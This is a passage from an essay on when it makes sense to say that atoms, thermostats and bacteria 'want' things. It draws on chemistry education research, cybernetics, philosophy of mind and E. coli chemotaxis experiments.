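For the shorthand to be correct, the landscape must also be smooth enough. A ball on rough ground stops in the nearest dip, and a molecule with a high energy barrier in its way stays as it is. Saying "in order to" about either would lead the listener to expect an outcome that never happens. On the most favorable version of the unless-prevented reading, saying that a gas or molecule "wants" something is a claim about how many starting points lead to one result, and the claim is useful when it's true.

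### Atoms that "want" full shells

Students may not recognize the shorthand as shorthand. Vicente Talanquer examined university textbooks for *Explanations and teleology in chemistry education* (2007) and found that explanations by purpose cluster around laws under which some quantity reaches a maximum or minimum, which agrees well with Birch. He thought such explanations had some value in teaching but could also lead students into misconceptions.

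In 2013 he published a survey of which explanations students prefer. One question was why an oxygen atom tends to form two bonds. Students could choose the explanation that this satisfies the octet rule, a rule of thumb that atoms end up with eight electrons in their outer shell. Or they could choose the explanation that oxygen has two half-filled orbitals, regions around the atom with room for an electron from another atom. RSC Education's *Students prefer teleological explanations* reports that 74 per cent of students in their second semester of general chemistry preferred the octet rule, and that students at every level up to postgraduate strongly preferred explanations by purpose.

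The survey shows that most students are content with an explanation that names the end state and leaves out the cause. The 74 per cent doesn't show that three-quarters of them think oxygen has wishes. "To satisfy the octet rule" is familiar to them, it is short, and it gives the right number of bonds. RSC Education mentions all three as possible reasons for the preference. A student could choose the phrase while thinking of the rule as a summary of what atoms do.

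An interview can go further, because the interviewer can ask what the student means. *The secret life of the chemical bond* (Taber and Watts, 1996) describes a conversation about a diagram of a sodium atom with a first-year A-level student, called Jas in the paper. She said the atom would want to lose an electron if something else acted on it, but on its own it was happy. The interviewer then tried stronger words. Jas agreed that the atom likes to form compounds, that it enjoys forming them and, after a laugh and a pause, that it gets its kicks from forming them. When asked how the atom knows what it wants, she said that with a chlorine atom nearby it "would realise" that it could reach a lower energy by giving up an electron.

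Later she said that atoms don't think and that bonding just happens. She then agreed that an atom left out of a reaction would probably be jealous, but when the interviewer asked what feelings it had, she said it had none. Many of the stronger words came from the interviewer, and a polite student may go along with her teacher, so her agreement with "enjoys" is weak evidence. But "happy" and "realise" were her own words. She was also a capable student who easily passed her chemistry test a week later.

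Taber and Watts distinguish two ways of saying that atoms "want" something. In weak anthropomorphism, which they regard as useful, the speaker knows that atoms have no desires and uses the word as a metaphor. They cite classroom research by Jay Lemke in which 80 or 90 per cent of a class was engaged when the teacher spoke of electrons in human terms, against 20 to 25 per cent during formal scientific talk. In strong anthropomorphism, the desire serves as the explanation, as when someone says that sodium reacts with chlorine because it wants a full outer shell. A student satisfied with that has no reason to ask about energy and electric fields, and she will be stuck when she gets to hydrogen bonds or the weak forces between molecules, which full shells do little to explain. Taber (2013) later described the idea that atoms need to fill their shells as an impediment to progress in the subject.

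The full-shell story is wrong even about how atoms behave. A gas expands when nothing prevents it, but a sodium atom alone in empty space keeps its outer electron, even though nothing prevents it from losing it. Removing the electron takes about 5.1 electronvolts (a unit of energy suited to single atoms), and a chlorine atom releases only about 3.6 when it takes the electron in. The attraction between the two charged atoms supplies the other 1.5 once they are close together. So if wanting something means doing it unless prevented, sodium doesn't want a full shell, and Jas was closer to the truth when she said that the atom on its own was happy as it was.

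Another student, whom Taber and Watts call N, was asked about the weak forces between iodine molecules. N explained that the electrons in a molecule may all be towards one side for a moment, which leaves one end slightly negative and the other slightly positive, and that this disturbs the electrons of the next molecule so that the two attract. Partway through, N remarked that the molecules "want to be joined together". The explanation is just as complete without that remark, whereas the wanting is the only explanation offered in "sodium reacts because it wants a full shell".

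## The thermostat

Unlike a box of gas with an imbalance between its two halves, a room with a thermostat contains a part that responds to an imbalance. The thermostat measures the temperature, and the further the measurement falls below the setting, the more heat the heater gives out. This is called negative feedback because the response opposes the change. In positive feedback the response adds to the change, as when a microphone too close to its loudspeaker picks up a squeal and the loudspeaker plays it back louder. Negative feedback devices are much older than the theory of them. *The Engineering of Purpose* traces them to Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC, who kept the water in a clock at a constant level with something like the float valve in a modern toilet tank.

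To see how much difference feedback makes, suppose that a room at temperature T loses heat at a rate k(T − Tout), where Tout is the temperature outdoors and k depends on the walls and windows. A heater without a thermostat supplies a constant power P. The room settles at the temperature where the loss equals the supply:

k(T − Tout) = P, so T = Tout + P/k

If a heater keeps a room 27 degrees warmer than the air outdoors, the room settles at 67°F when it is 40°F outside and at 57°F when it is 30°F. A bigger heater would make the room warmer, but a 10-degree fall outdoors would still lower the room's temperature by 10 degrees.

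Now add a thermostat that makes the heating power proportional to the gap between the setting and the room, g(Tset − T). The balance becomes

g(Tset − T) = k(T − Tout), so T = (g × Tset + k × Tout) / (g + k)

With g = 9k, the room's temperature is nine-tenths of the setting plus one-tenth of the temperature outdoors. Put the dial at 70, and the two heaters compare like this:

| Outdoors | Room with constant heater | Room with thermostat | Power under the thermostat |
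| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 67 | 67 | 27k |
| 30 | 57 | 66 | 36k |

The 10-degree fall outdoors now lowers the room by one degree. Just after the cold arrives, the room is losing 37k and receiving 27k, so it cools. As it cools, the gap between the room's temperature and 70 widens and the heater gives out more, until at 66 the room loses and receives 36k. It never reaches 70, because the heater would give out nothing at that temperature. With a stronger response, g = 99k, the room stays closer to 70 and falls by only a tenth of a degree.

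(Most household thermostats just switch the furnace on and off. To keep a room at about 70, a furnace with a power of 60k has to run half the time when it is 40 outdoors and two-thirds of the time when it is 30.)

This is the simplest form of persistence, and the gas lacks it. It also improves the claim that the system "wants" a warm room. On the unless-prevented reading, the constant heater also "wants" the room at 67, but only if any change in the weather counts as prevention. With a thermostat, only extreme weather has to count. If the heater can supply no more than 60k, it reaches its limit when the outdoor temperature is about 3°F, and each further degree of cold outside lowers the room temperature by one degree. A heater also can't cool the room on a 90-degree day.

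The equation by itself doesn't show that anything is measuring the temperature. If we replaced the heater with an enormous tank of water at 70°F, behind a thin wall that lets heat through nine times as easily as the outer walls do, the room would still settle at 67 and 66, though heat would just be flowing from a warm place to a cooler one. But an electrician could rewire the thermostat so that the heater gives out *more* heat as the room gets warmer. Nobody could do that with the tank, since heat doesn't flow by itself from cold water into a hot room. Nagel's orthogonality condition, which the marble in the bowl failed, distinguishes the heater from the tank, because the laws of physics alone fix how the tank responds to the room, while the heater's response also depends on the thermostat's mechanism.

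Feedback can also mislead an observer. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a hypothetical scientist who studies houses without knowing about thermostats. He finds that cold weather has no visible effect on indoor temperatures, although houses in cold places burn more gas. In summer the houses burn much less gas and are a little warmer, so he wonders whether burning gas cools a house. He would do better to look for something that stays steady when he would expect it to change, and then for what changes instead.

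### Purpose as negative feedback

The best-known attempt to define purpose by this mechanism is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. It proposed classifying behaviour by an object's inputs and outputs, leaving aside how the object works inside. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

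They divide behaviour step by step, and each step takes up one branch of the step before:

| Kind of behaviour | What marks it | Their examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passive | The object doesn't supply the energy | A thrown object, a soaring bird |
| Active but purposeless | There is no particular final condition | A clock |
| Purposeful, without feedback | No signal from the goal corrects the movement once it has begun | A snake striking at a frog |
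| Purposeful, with feedback, not predictive | The error at each moment guides the movement | An amoeba following a source |
| Purposeful, with feedback, predictive | The object heads for where the goal will be | A cat chasing a mouse |

A heating system with a thermostat belongs in the fourth row. Whether it counts as active depends on where we draw its boundary, because the thermostat itself produces no heat and the furnace burns gas from the mains. *The Teleological Mechanism*, a forum post that restates the classification, raises the same doubt about plants, which run on stored energy that came from the sun.

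Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour "purposeful" if an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal, which they define as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. They admit that this definition is vague, but it still excludes some machines. People design clocks for a purpose, but the hands aren't moving toward any particular position. A person can use a gun for a purpose or fire it at random, whereas a target-seeking torpedo has a purpose built into the way it works.

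Rosenblueth and colleagues claim that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because some signal from the goal must direct it at some time. A snake's strike is hard to fit to this claim, because it ends before the snake's eyes could correct it. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that in such cases a signal from the goal only starts the movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour that feedback corrects along the way.

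Their definition removes an old objection to talk of purpose, that it makes a future event cause a present one. The heater switches on at eleven because the room is colder than the thermostat's setting at that moment, not because the room will be warm at midnight.

It also predicts a failure that nobody would expect from the word "wants" alone. If a machine that steers towards a moving light turns too far, the light ends up on its other side, and the machine gets a stronger signal to turn back. It can then overshoot by more each time until it misses the light altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this with patients who have a diseased cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the head. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills, even though the patient wants to drink as much as anyone does.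 From this resemblance, they suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

### Taylor's criticism and the reply

The philosopher Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, thought that these definitions were far too broad. If behaviour is any change in an object relative to its surroundings, then a still object behaves when things move around it, as a lamp post does when a bus goes by. "Correlation" is also too broad, because in its ordinary sense two things are correlated if they have any mutual relationship. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

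The heating system shows how serious this last doubt is. If a goal is a final condition, an oil-fired furnace has the goal of emptying its tank, since it supplies its own energy, moves steadily towards that state, and stops when it gets there. We don't say that the furnace wants to use up its oil. The obvious reason is that we know why people buy furnaces, but a better one is that the furnace burns oil faster when somebody opens a window and not when somebody tops up the tank. So feedback can answer Taylor on this point, but only if a goal is defined as a variable that the system protects instead of a final condition.

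The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* printed Taylor's criticism, a reply and a rejoinder. In the reply, *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in their paper. They gave the example, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, of a car that follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls were guiding it instead of a human driver.

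For the next two seconds, it would make no difference to the man whether a driver or a machine was steering the car at him, and he should jump either way. If he hides in a shop, a driver might park and wait, while a machine that steers towards a moving shape would probably lose him. An engineer could build a machine that waits too, and could keep adding abilities until the two cars behaved alike in every situation. Rosenblueth and Wiener would then have a strong case for treating the two alike, but it would rest on much more than negative feedback.

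Nahas notes that the reply also widened the definition to include passive things with purposes, such as a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel. This is a large concession, because a weighted wheel settles with its heavy side down for the same reason that a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. "Purposeful" therefore no longer distinguishes the torpedo from the marble, and only the narrower word "teleological" still could.

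Taylor himself thought purposeful behaviour needs a desire and a belief, though he used both words broadly. In his sense, a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair.

### The cat at the empty mousehole

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a different problem. Suppose a cat crouches in front of an empty mousehole, waiting for a mouse. Any observer would say that the cat's behaviour aims at catching a mouse. But because there is no mouse, no signal from one can guide the cat, and the cat can't reach any correlation with one. A definition of purpose as a relation between a thing and its goal therefore fails whenever the goal doesn't exist.

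The cat would leave the hole if a mouse ran across the kitchen behind it, so staying near the hole isn't its real goal, even though it gets signals from the hole.

The unless-prevented reading handles this case better. Its starting conditions S can include a mouse in the hole, in which case the claim is about what the cat would do if a mouse were there. That claim can be true even though the hole is empty, but nobody can test it without putting a mouse there.

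A thermostat's goal can also be missing. When the furnace breaks down on a January night, no room in the house is at 70°F, and the thermostat's switch stays closed until morning. The switch depends on the gap between the sensor's reading and the dial's setting, which both exist, so it doesn't need a signal from a warm room. The definition still works if we replace "signals from the goal" with "comparison with a set value".

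That repair relies on the set value, which is inside the device, and Rosenblueth and colleagues had meant to leave internal workings out of their account. The problem is greater for the cat. A dial position is a very simple stand-in for a goal, but whatever stands in for the mouse has to keep the cat at one hole for an hour and then send it across the kitchen. That is much closer to an inner representation in Okasha's sense.

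### The room or the sensor?

It is less clear what the thermostat's goal is. It might be to keep the room at 70°F, or only to keep the sensor at 70°F. On an ordinary day the room and the sensor are at the same temperature, so records of the heating system at work fit both answers equally well, no matter how many years they cover.

To separate them, someone has to interfere. Suppose that it is 40 outdoors, the dial is at 70, and a child tapes an ice pack to the thermostat that keeps the sensor 10 degrees colder than the room. The heating power is now 9k(80 − T), because the sensor reads T − 10. The new balance comes out like this:

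| | Room | Sensor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the ice pack | 67 | 67 |
| With the ice pack | 76 | 66 |

The ice alone would have cooled the sensor by 10 degrees, but the heating system cancelled nine of them by heating the room from three degrees below the setting to six degrees above it. By the test of persistence, then, the system protects the temperature of the sensor, even when this makes the room uncomfortable. An electric blanket similarly overheats the bed if its control lies on a cold window sill. Powers (1989), in *Living Control Systems*, takes this to be true of behaviour in general, arguing that an organism controls its own perceptual input.

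*If Anyone Builds It* describes a thermostat whose thermometer is stuck at 67°F. The thermostat keeps the heater running and doesn't detect that anything is wrong when the reading never rises. If it is 40°F outdoors and the furnace is the on-off kind with a power of 60k, the room climbs to 100°F. With the proportional heater, the measured gap from the set point stays at three degrees, so the power stays at 27k and the thermostat behaves like the constant heater. The room then stays at 67°F, and nobody notices the fault until the weather changes.

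Suppose instead that the sensor sticks at 70. The heater stops, and the room cools to 40. We can say that the thermostat wanted its sensor at 70 and has what it wanted. Or we can say that it wanted a warm room and falsely believes the room is warm, just as, on Stalnaker's account, the man who walks the wrong way can still want bread. A false belief can explain the ice pack case too. If a thermostat can have false beliefs, tampering with the sensor can't show that it doesn't want the room at 70. The unless-prevented reading doesn't include beliefs, so on that reading the tampering does show that the thermostat wants the sensor, rather than the room, at 70.

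A person's behavior gives us more evidence of what they want. Someone who wants a warm room and sees 70 on the thermometer while their breath is steaming will tap the glass, fetch another thermometer, or put a hand on the radiator. They treat the reading as evidence about the room. A simple thermostat has one source of information and one thing it can do, so it can't behave differently depending on whether it wants a warm room or a reading of 70. This is a reason to think there is no further fact about which one it wants.

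There *is* a fact about what the device is for. Okasha discusses a biological parallel from the philosopher Larry Wright. Some freshwater plankton move up and down during the day, and experiments with artificial lamps show that they are following the light. Wright thought the benefit was a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it is more likely to be something like avoiding predators. Either way, the plankton's behaviour tracks light, but its function is to secure something else that usually goes with the light. Similarly, the thermostat's behaviour tracks the sensor, and its function is to keep people comfortable. A householder who says that the thermostat "wants the room at 70" is usually describing its function, and she will be right about the room as long as nothing stops the sensor from registering the room's temperature.

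### Does a thermostat have beliefs?

The computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defended talk of a thermostat's false beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) treats the legitimacy and the usefulness of such talk as separate questions. He argues that saying a machine has a belief or a want is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, work out what it did or will do, or repair it.

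For a simple thermostat he proposes three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no beliefs to it about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo. One of his criteria for choosing a set of beliefs is to use as few as will account for what the machine does, so a stone that never does anything gets none.

McCarthy concedes that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, and that he was partly trying to provoke. But he also had practical arguments for ascribing them. One thermostat may use a bending metal strip and another an electronic circuit, but the same three beliefs fit both. Belief language also helped him think about a fault in his own house. When it was too hot upstairs, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace's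 thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither was mistaken. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but the valve had stuck. Describing the devices this way separates errors of belief from failures of action, which need different repairs. For the same reason, if somebody cut a thermostat's wires to the furnace, he would still say that it knows the room is too cold.

A plumber could get the same guidance from "the sensor reads low" and "the valve is stuck", and he would also know where to look. This is a device description, which covers what each part does with its inputs and leaves out goals. It is easy to use when there are so few parts. McCarthy's better examples are larger systems, such as a program that shares a computer among many users. If the program refuses to run someone's work, an engineer can ask whether it "believes" the user has spent his quota, long before she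 understands the code.

The philosopher John Searle, who argued that running a program is not enough for having a mind, was unconvinced. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints his story of asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, to which McCarthy answered with the three beliefs. Searle admired the courage of this answer but counted it among the exaggerated claims made for computers. He replied that a thermostat behaves only *as if* it had beliefs, while people really have them. If "as if" were enough, he argued, everything would have a mind. Water running downhill behaves as if it were trying to reach the bottom and cleverly seeking out the easiest way, but a theory of the mind has to distinguish a person from a stream.

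This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that a thermostat believes things as people do. It is weaker against McCarthy's test of usefulness, because we learn nothing by ascribing beliefs to the stream that we couldn't learn from its slope. And if real belief depends on what goes on inside a thing, Searle needs to say which inner facts matter and how much of them is enough.

Daniel Dennett thought that no sharp line could answer this. His essay *True Believers* points out that a thermostat's three beliefs don't have to be about temperature. If the same mechanism is connected to a float and a tap, it regulates the water in a tank, and its "too cold" becomes "too low", though nothing inside it has changed. The thermostat could also be given more ways to learn about the room and act on what it learns, such as seeing whether people are shivering and ordering more fuel when fuel runs low.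 With each addition it becomes harder to connect the device to anything except a room with people in it, and so more natural to say that its states are about that room. Dennett saw no point in this series at which beliefs that had been a manner of speaking would suddenly become real. Searle could answer that every device in the series, however long it gets, has only "as if" beliefs. But he would be relying on something other than behaviour, so the two of them disagree mainly about what kind of fact a belief is, rather than about thermostats.

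If usefulness is the only test, some cases should fail it, and Dennett gave one. We could say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay where it was, so we would correctly predict that the lectern will stay too. The lectern also satisfies the unless-prevented reading, since it stays put unless somebody moves it. But everyone already knew it would stay put, so the belief and desire add nothing.

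The word "wants" is a little more useful for a thermostat. Someone who knows only that a house has a working thermostat set to 70 can predict that the room will be near 70 in January and in March, without knowing how thick the walls are or how cold the night was. A technician with the wiring diagram can make the same prediction, and she can also predict what will happen if a child tapes an ice pack to the thermostat.

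## A bacterium swimming towards food

A thermostat responds to whatever air reaches it, but the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, about a thousandth of a millimetre across, can swim to a better place. When someone dips a thin tube of aspartate, an amino acid, into water full of *E. coli*, the bacteria gather at the mouth of the tube and then go in. Biologists call this chemotaxis, movement guided by a chemical, and even specialists describe it in terms of likes and wants. Howard Berg, a biophysicist who did much to work out how chemotaxis works, wrote in *How bacteria swim* (Atlas of Science) that the cells swim towards a chemical if they like its taste.

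### Runs and tumbles

Berg and Douglas Brown built a microscope that automatically follows one swimming cell, and published the tracks in 1972. A cell swims fairly straight for a while, jerks about on the spot for a moment, and sets off again in a new direction. Biologists now call the straight stretches runs and the jerks tumbles. Lecuit's Collège de France lecture *Cellular Motility* reproduces the track of a cell that made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, swimming at about 21 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) a second. Its runs therefore lasted about a second on average, and the longest lasted 3.6 seconds. Tumbles are much shorter, with a mean length of 0.14 seconds under Berg and Brown's conditions, according to *Distribution of reorientation during bacterial tumbles*.

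After each tumble, the cell heads off more or less at random rather than steering, but the run tends to last longer if the cell happens to be swimming towards more aspartate.

A small difference in run length is enough to carry a bacterium towards food. Suppose a cell can swim only straight up or down the gradient, at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last 1.2 seconds going up and 1 second going down. Each pair of runs takes it 24 micrometres up and 20 down, a gain of 4. With two tumbles of a tenth of a second each, the pair takes 2.4 seconds, so the cell climbs at about 1.7 micrometres a second and covers a millimetre in ten minutes. (A real cell also swims sideways, so its best runs have to lengthen by more than a fifth to achieve this.) Berg (1988), in *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis*, simulated 100 cells for ten minutes each and got the same average climbing speed, about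 8 per cent of their swimming speed.

A molecule in the box of gas was equally likely to cross the middle whether the other half was crowded or empty, but the cell's chance of tumbling depends on whether its last few seconds of swimming have brought it to a higher concentration of aspartate.

### A four-second memory

*E. coli* has to compare the water it is in now with the water it was in shortly before. In principle, a cell could instead compare the water at its front with the water at its back, but Berg explains why this wouldn't work for *E. coli*. A swimming cell always meets more molecules at the front because it is moving, so every direction would seem to be an improvement.

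To find out how far back the comparison goes, Berg and his colleagues stuck cells to a glass surface by a single flagellum, one of the long filaments that drive them. The motor then turned the whole cell, and they could watch which way it turned. One direction produces runs in a free cell and the other produces tumbles. They gave each cell a very brief puff of aspartate. For about a second the motor favoured the running direction, for the next three seconds it favoured the tumbling direction, and then it went back to normal. The two effects were equal in size. Roughly, then, the cell responds to

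signal = average concentration over the last second − average over the three seconds before that

though the real weighting is a smooth curve. A positive signal lengthens runs in proportion. A slightly negative one has no effect, which is why Berg called *E. coli* an optimist.

If the concentration has been rising by one unit a second and has now reached 100, the two averages are 99.5 and 97.5, and the signal is 2. If the concentration has been constant for the last four seconds, the signal is zero, whether the concentration is 100 or 1,000.

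The memory consists of small chemical tags called methyl groups. When aspartate binds to receptors on the cell's surface, the receptors quickly turn down an enzyme inside the cell that causes tumbling. A second enzyme then adds methyl groups to the receptors, which slowly brings the first enzyme's activity back up, and a third removes them if that activity goes too high. The number of methyl groups therefore reflects the concentration a few seconds ago, and the first enzyme's activity reflects how far the present concentration differs from it. Mutants that lack the second and third enzymes show the first second of the response to a puff but not the three seconds after it.

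This mechanism uses negative feedback to restore the cell's ordinary rate of tumbling. A thermostat's dial represents a target of 70°F whatever the room's temperature. *E. coli* has a chemical record of past aspartate levels, but nothing in this mechanism represents a target level.

In 1974, Brown and Berg showed the effect of such a rule by putting swimming cells in a solution where an enzyme produced an attractant, glutamate, everywhere at once. No direction was better than any other, but runs got longer whichever way a cell was heading. The rule predicts this result, but thinking of the cells as looking for the way to more glutamate gives no reason to expect it.

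### How much of the information does the cell use?

Molecules of aspartate reach the cell at random moments, so even a perfect sensor couldn't be certain whether the concentration was rising. In 1977 Berg and Edward Purcell calculated the resulting limit on accuracy and argued that bacteria come close to it.

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, measured how much of the information available from arriving molecules the bacteria use. They tracked swimming cells to find how fast the concentration around each cell changes, and measured the activity of the enzyme that controls tumbling in single cells while changing the aspartate concentration in small steps. In shallow gradients, the enzyme's activity carried only about 1 per cent of the information that the arriving molecules could have supplied. The share rose to about 10 per cent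 in the steepest gradient, mostly because even a poor sensor can detect a steep rise. Noise inside the cell obscures the rest. In a gradient a centimetre long, a typical cell gets about 0.01 bits a second, or one yes-or-no answer every 100 seconds.

The cell makes good use of the little information it has. Mattingly and colleagues had earlier calculated how fast any cell could climb a gradient with a given supply of information, and typical cells came near this limit. *E. coli* therefore uses its information efficiently, though it captures only a small part of what the arriving molecules carry. Endres (2026) reports in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* that simulated cells using all of that information climbed only a few times faster. The gain is small because the greatest possible speed grows roughly with the square root of the information, so a hundred times more information would raise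 it at most tenfold.

A mathematical model by Endres (2026), in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, suggests why such a noisy cell does so well. In a shallow gradient its average speed of climbing is

swimming speed × α × g ÷ 2

where g is the steepness of the gradient and α is the strength of the cell's response. The noise doesn't appear. It makes some runs too long and others too short, but it does so equally in all directions, and the errors cancel. A slime mould cell, by contrast, estimates the direction of the gradient across its body and then moves that way, so when noise spoils the estimate, it goes wrong. *E. coli* has no estimate of direction to spoil. The cancellation holds only for weak gradients and simple kinds of noise, and a cell with a quieter sensor could perhaps afford a stronger response and climb faster, which would reconcile the model with the simulations.

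### Sugar that the cell can't use

Experiments that Julius Adler published in 1969 count against the idea that *E. coli* wants food, if it wants anything. Adler put a thin tube of a chemical into a suspension of bacteria, waited an hour, rinsed the outside of the tube, and counted the bacteria inside. In the pages that Lecuit reproduces, the best concentration of glucose attracted about 187,000. Glycerol attracted no more than the few thousand that wander into a tube of plain solution, though the cells can live on glycerol alone.

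He also tested mutants that couldn't use galactose, a sugar that attracts normal cells. One strain had a fault in each of three genes for the enzymes that break galactose down, and another lacked those genes entirely. Both swam strongly towards it. The amino acid serine attracts normal cells too. They turn serine into pyruvate and burn it readily, but a tube of pyruvate doesn't attract them. Adler concluded that the cells detect the attractants themselves, rather than the energy or the products they get from them. (Berg describes two other sensory systems, one for sugars that the cell is carrying inside and one for oxygen, and these are tied more closely to what the cell can use.)

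"*E. coli* wants food" fails on the unless-prevented reading, because the cells didn't swim to the glycerol even though nothing stood in their way. "*E. coli* wants galactose" does better. If S covers healthy cells within a millimetre of the tube, and P lists walls and poisons, most of the cells will end up where there is more galactose, including those that can't use it.

In Dickinson's test, a rat pressed a lever less once its reward had become unattractive. By contrast, the mutants swim towards galactose even though it is useless to them, which looks like habit. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the rat learned that its reward had changed, while galactose had never been useful to the mutants.

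The behaviour tracks galactose, while its function is presumably to feed the cell. Similarly, Larry Wright's plankton track light but benefit from something else. Wright thought that a function could also be a later consequence of reaching the goal. Swimming gets a normal cell to galactose, galactose gives it energy, and energy gives it offspring. Okasha objects that if the last step in such a sequence helps the organism, so do the earlier ones, and that picking out one of them as *the* function is partly a matter of convention. He is right about normal cells. But Adler's mutants still swim to galactose even though it gives them no energy, so an experimenter can find out which step controls the behaviour even if nobody can say which one is its function.

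The philosopher Fred Dretske used another bacterium to ask whether such a creature can make a mistake. Some aquatic bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field points down as well as north, so northern bacteria that follow it swim down into the mud, away from oxygen that would harm them. If someone moves one to the southern hemisphere, it swims up towards the oxygen and may die.

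We could say that the magnets are there to indicate where the oxygen-free water is, and that in the south they get it wrong. Or we could say that they are there to indicate the direction of the field, that they do so correctly, and that the bacterium is merely in the wrong ocean. Dretske saw no fact about so simple an organism that would settle it. He thought the answer could become definite in a creature that learns new signs of the same danger, since the danger would then be the only thing all the signs had in common. (Biologists later found that many magnetic bacteria also sense oxygen directly, so the real ones have a little more to go on than Dretske's.)

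### The wasp and the cricket

Interventions can expose a fixed routine in more complicated organisms. The best-known case is the digger wasp *Sphex*, which paralyses a cricket to feed its young. The wasp drags the cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to look round, comes out, and pulls the cricket in. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that when he moved the cricket a few inches away while the wasp was inside, the wasp came out, dragged the cricket back to the entrance, and went in alone again. He did this forty times to the same wasp, with the same result each time.

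Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces how cognitive science came to use this as a standard example of behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical. The engineer Dean Wooldridge retold it in 1963, the writer Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" from it, and Dennett used the example for thirty years. They left out what Fabre reported next. In another colony of the same species, a wasp fell for the trick two or three times, then took the cricket by the antennae and dragged it straight in. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner than others.

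Later tests were just as mixed. George and Elizabeth Peckham found an American wasp that went straight in after four removals on one day and seven on another. In the most systematic test, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann studied 31 wasps, moving each one's prey to fifteen different places in random order. Twelve repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the routine and took the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

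If Anyone Builds It treats Fabre's two wasp colonies as differing in how wantlike their behaviour is. The wasp that changes its behaviour acts as though it has learned that the old routine will fail again. But it might only be following another fixed rule, such as skipping a step after several failures. It would also be strange for two colonies of one species to have a large mental difference.

Even a wasp that never stops repeating its visit to the burrow can be flexible about the job as a whole. Brockmann thought the repeated visits useful, because prey pulled in backwards easily gets stuck in the burrow. In a related wasp, Walter Teschner noticed that some individuals turn round inside the burrow, come out head first and seize the prey. To skip the visit, they would have to learn a new way of turning. The Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends, who got up to twenty repetitions from another relative,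 found that it looks after several nests at once. When he changed the number of caterpillars in an artificial nest, the wasp's first visit of the day determined how many more it brought, even on the following day.

A *Portia* spider follows a rigid rule, choosing each move by the horizontal lines in view, and the result is a detour that looks planned. Okasha, following the psychologist Louise Barrett, notes that a simple mechanism can produce complex behaviour by relying on regularities in its surroundings. An experimenter looking for the mechanism should therefore disturb the regularity, by changing the lines for the spider or raising the glutamate everywhere at once for *E. coli*.

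### Four accounts of what makes it goal-directed

Most writers on the subject would call chemotaxis goal-directed, but they disagree about why. In Okasha's summary, Mayr held that a goal-directed process is guided by a program shaped by natural selection and stops when it reaches its endpoint. Since the program exists before the process starts, the endpoint doesn't have to cause the process that leads to it. One of Mayr's examples was a bacterium moving towards higher oxygen levels.

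*E. coli* fits this account less neatly than one would expect. Its swimming has no endpoint. A cell at the richest spot keeps running and tumbling, and it stays nearby only because runs that bring it back last longer than runs that take it away. Mutants without a memory show that its genes supply the machinery, but genes encode proteins, and it is hard to find where they specify a goal. Okasha considers the genetic program a metaphor at best, because the activity of genes itself depends on their surroundings. Nagel objected more simply that the knee jerk is also programmed, yet nobody thinks it is aimed at anything.

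Nagel held that a system is goal-directed because of how its parts are organised, and that goal-directedness shows up as plasticity and persistence. *E. coli* shows plasticity by climbing the gradient from any starting point, and persistence by succeeding even though the jostling of water molecules can turn it by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds. It also meets his orthogonality condition, since mutants show that the same concentration can go with a different rate of tumbling. But Nagel's view doesn't settle what the goal is. Reaching galactose, getting more galactose bound to the receptors, and feeding all fit the ordinary behaviour of a normal cell, and the case for ruling out feeding came from altering the cell's insides.

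The philosopher Andrew Woodfield held that our core idea of a goal is something that somebody wants, and that we extend it to processes that arise from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. Nagel replied that nothing in a tadpole's genes is usefully like a desire to be a frog. The bacterium has a better candidate for such a state in the signal that lengthens its runs, which Berg half-jokingly called "happiness". The name fits because the signal resembles pleasure more than desire. It appears when conditions are improving and vanishes when they stop improving. Nora, who wants tea, thinks of tea when there is none, while a cell in plain water has no state that concerns galactose in particular. Whether the signal is close enough to wanting depends on how much likeness Woodfield requires.

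The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock look for the source of goal-directedness outside the organism. On Duke University's *Teleology*, McShea proposes that every goal-directed thing moves inside a larger field that directs it, as a homing torpedo moves within the sound spreading from a ship. The sound guides the torpedo back wherever it strays, which is supposed to explain both persistence and plasticity. A bacterium in a chemical gradient is almost an ideal case, because the cell wanders if someone stirs the water until the gradient is gone.

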